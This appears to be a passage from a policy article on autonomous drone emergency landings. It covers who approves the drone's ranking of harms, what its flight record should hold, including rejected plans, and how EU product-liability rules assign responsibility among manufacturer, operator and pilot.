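None of the proposals gives anyone the specific job of approving a ranking of harms. The manufacturer usually writes the ranking, and the authority might see it as one requirement among thousands. Since SORA lets an authority accept the designer's own declaration for a lower-risk flight, a drone could enter service with a ranking that nobody outside the company has read.

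One remedy is to put the ranking in a separate document of a few pages, with the definition of each harm, the probability thresholds and the results in a set of standard emergencies. The authority would approve it by name and number. Any later change, even to a single rank, would need a new approval. This fits EASA's general approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that updates to AI models should be controlled and documented.

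The operator would be a poor choice to set the ranking, because it owns the drone and may have customers waiting. But it knows things the manufacturer doesn't, such as which building is a school, and it could supply that information without changing the ranking.

Pilots' organisations want people to keep making such decisions. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-making authority. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) takes the same position on behalf of airline pilots' associations worldwide. This is practical in an airliner with two pilots on board, but somebody has to decide beforehand what a drone will do if it loses its link, and even a fixed instruction to land at once is a decision about who bears the risk.

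### What the drone should record

EASA would require organisations to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations, according to Halldale. The AI Act's high-risk requirements also include record-keeping. An ordinary flight recorder shows where a drone went and what its motors did. To find out why it chose a particular landing site, an investigator would also need:

- what the drone believed about each site, when it formed the belief and which sensor or map it came from;
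- every plan it considered, with the harms attached to each, including the plans it rejected;
- the version of the ranking and the thresholds in use;
- the state of the radio link and any alerts, orders or corrections that passed over it.

The record needs to include rejected plans, which are easy to overlook. If it shows only that a field looked empty, nobody can tell whether the road beside the field looked worse or the planner never proposed the road. There would be little data, perhaps a few hundred values a second, but the memory would have to survive a crash, because a drone without a link can't transmit the record.

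### Who answers for the result

With such a record, responsibility is often easy to assign. If a programmer reversed the ranks, the manufacturer is at fault. If the operator loaded a two-year-old map or flew in winds that the manual forbids, the operator is responsible. A remote pilot who ignored a clear alert with two minutes left to act has neglected a duty, but it would be unfair to blame a pilot who received the same alert two seconds before impact.

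Under the EU's new product liability directive, manufacturers can be liable for harm caused by defective software without proof that they were careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it doesn't, the court can presume that the product was defective. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep good records, even if they expect those records to be embarrassing.

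Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody made a mistake. Suppose an authority has approved the ranking, the sensors work, the labels are right, and the drone hits a parked car because every other site has people in it. The operator's insurer can simply pay for the car. But if every site within reach is occupied and the drone injures someone, a payment may settle the claim without establishing who chose that person. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists this among the questions authorities should ask applicants: "Who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation?"
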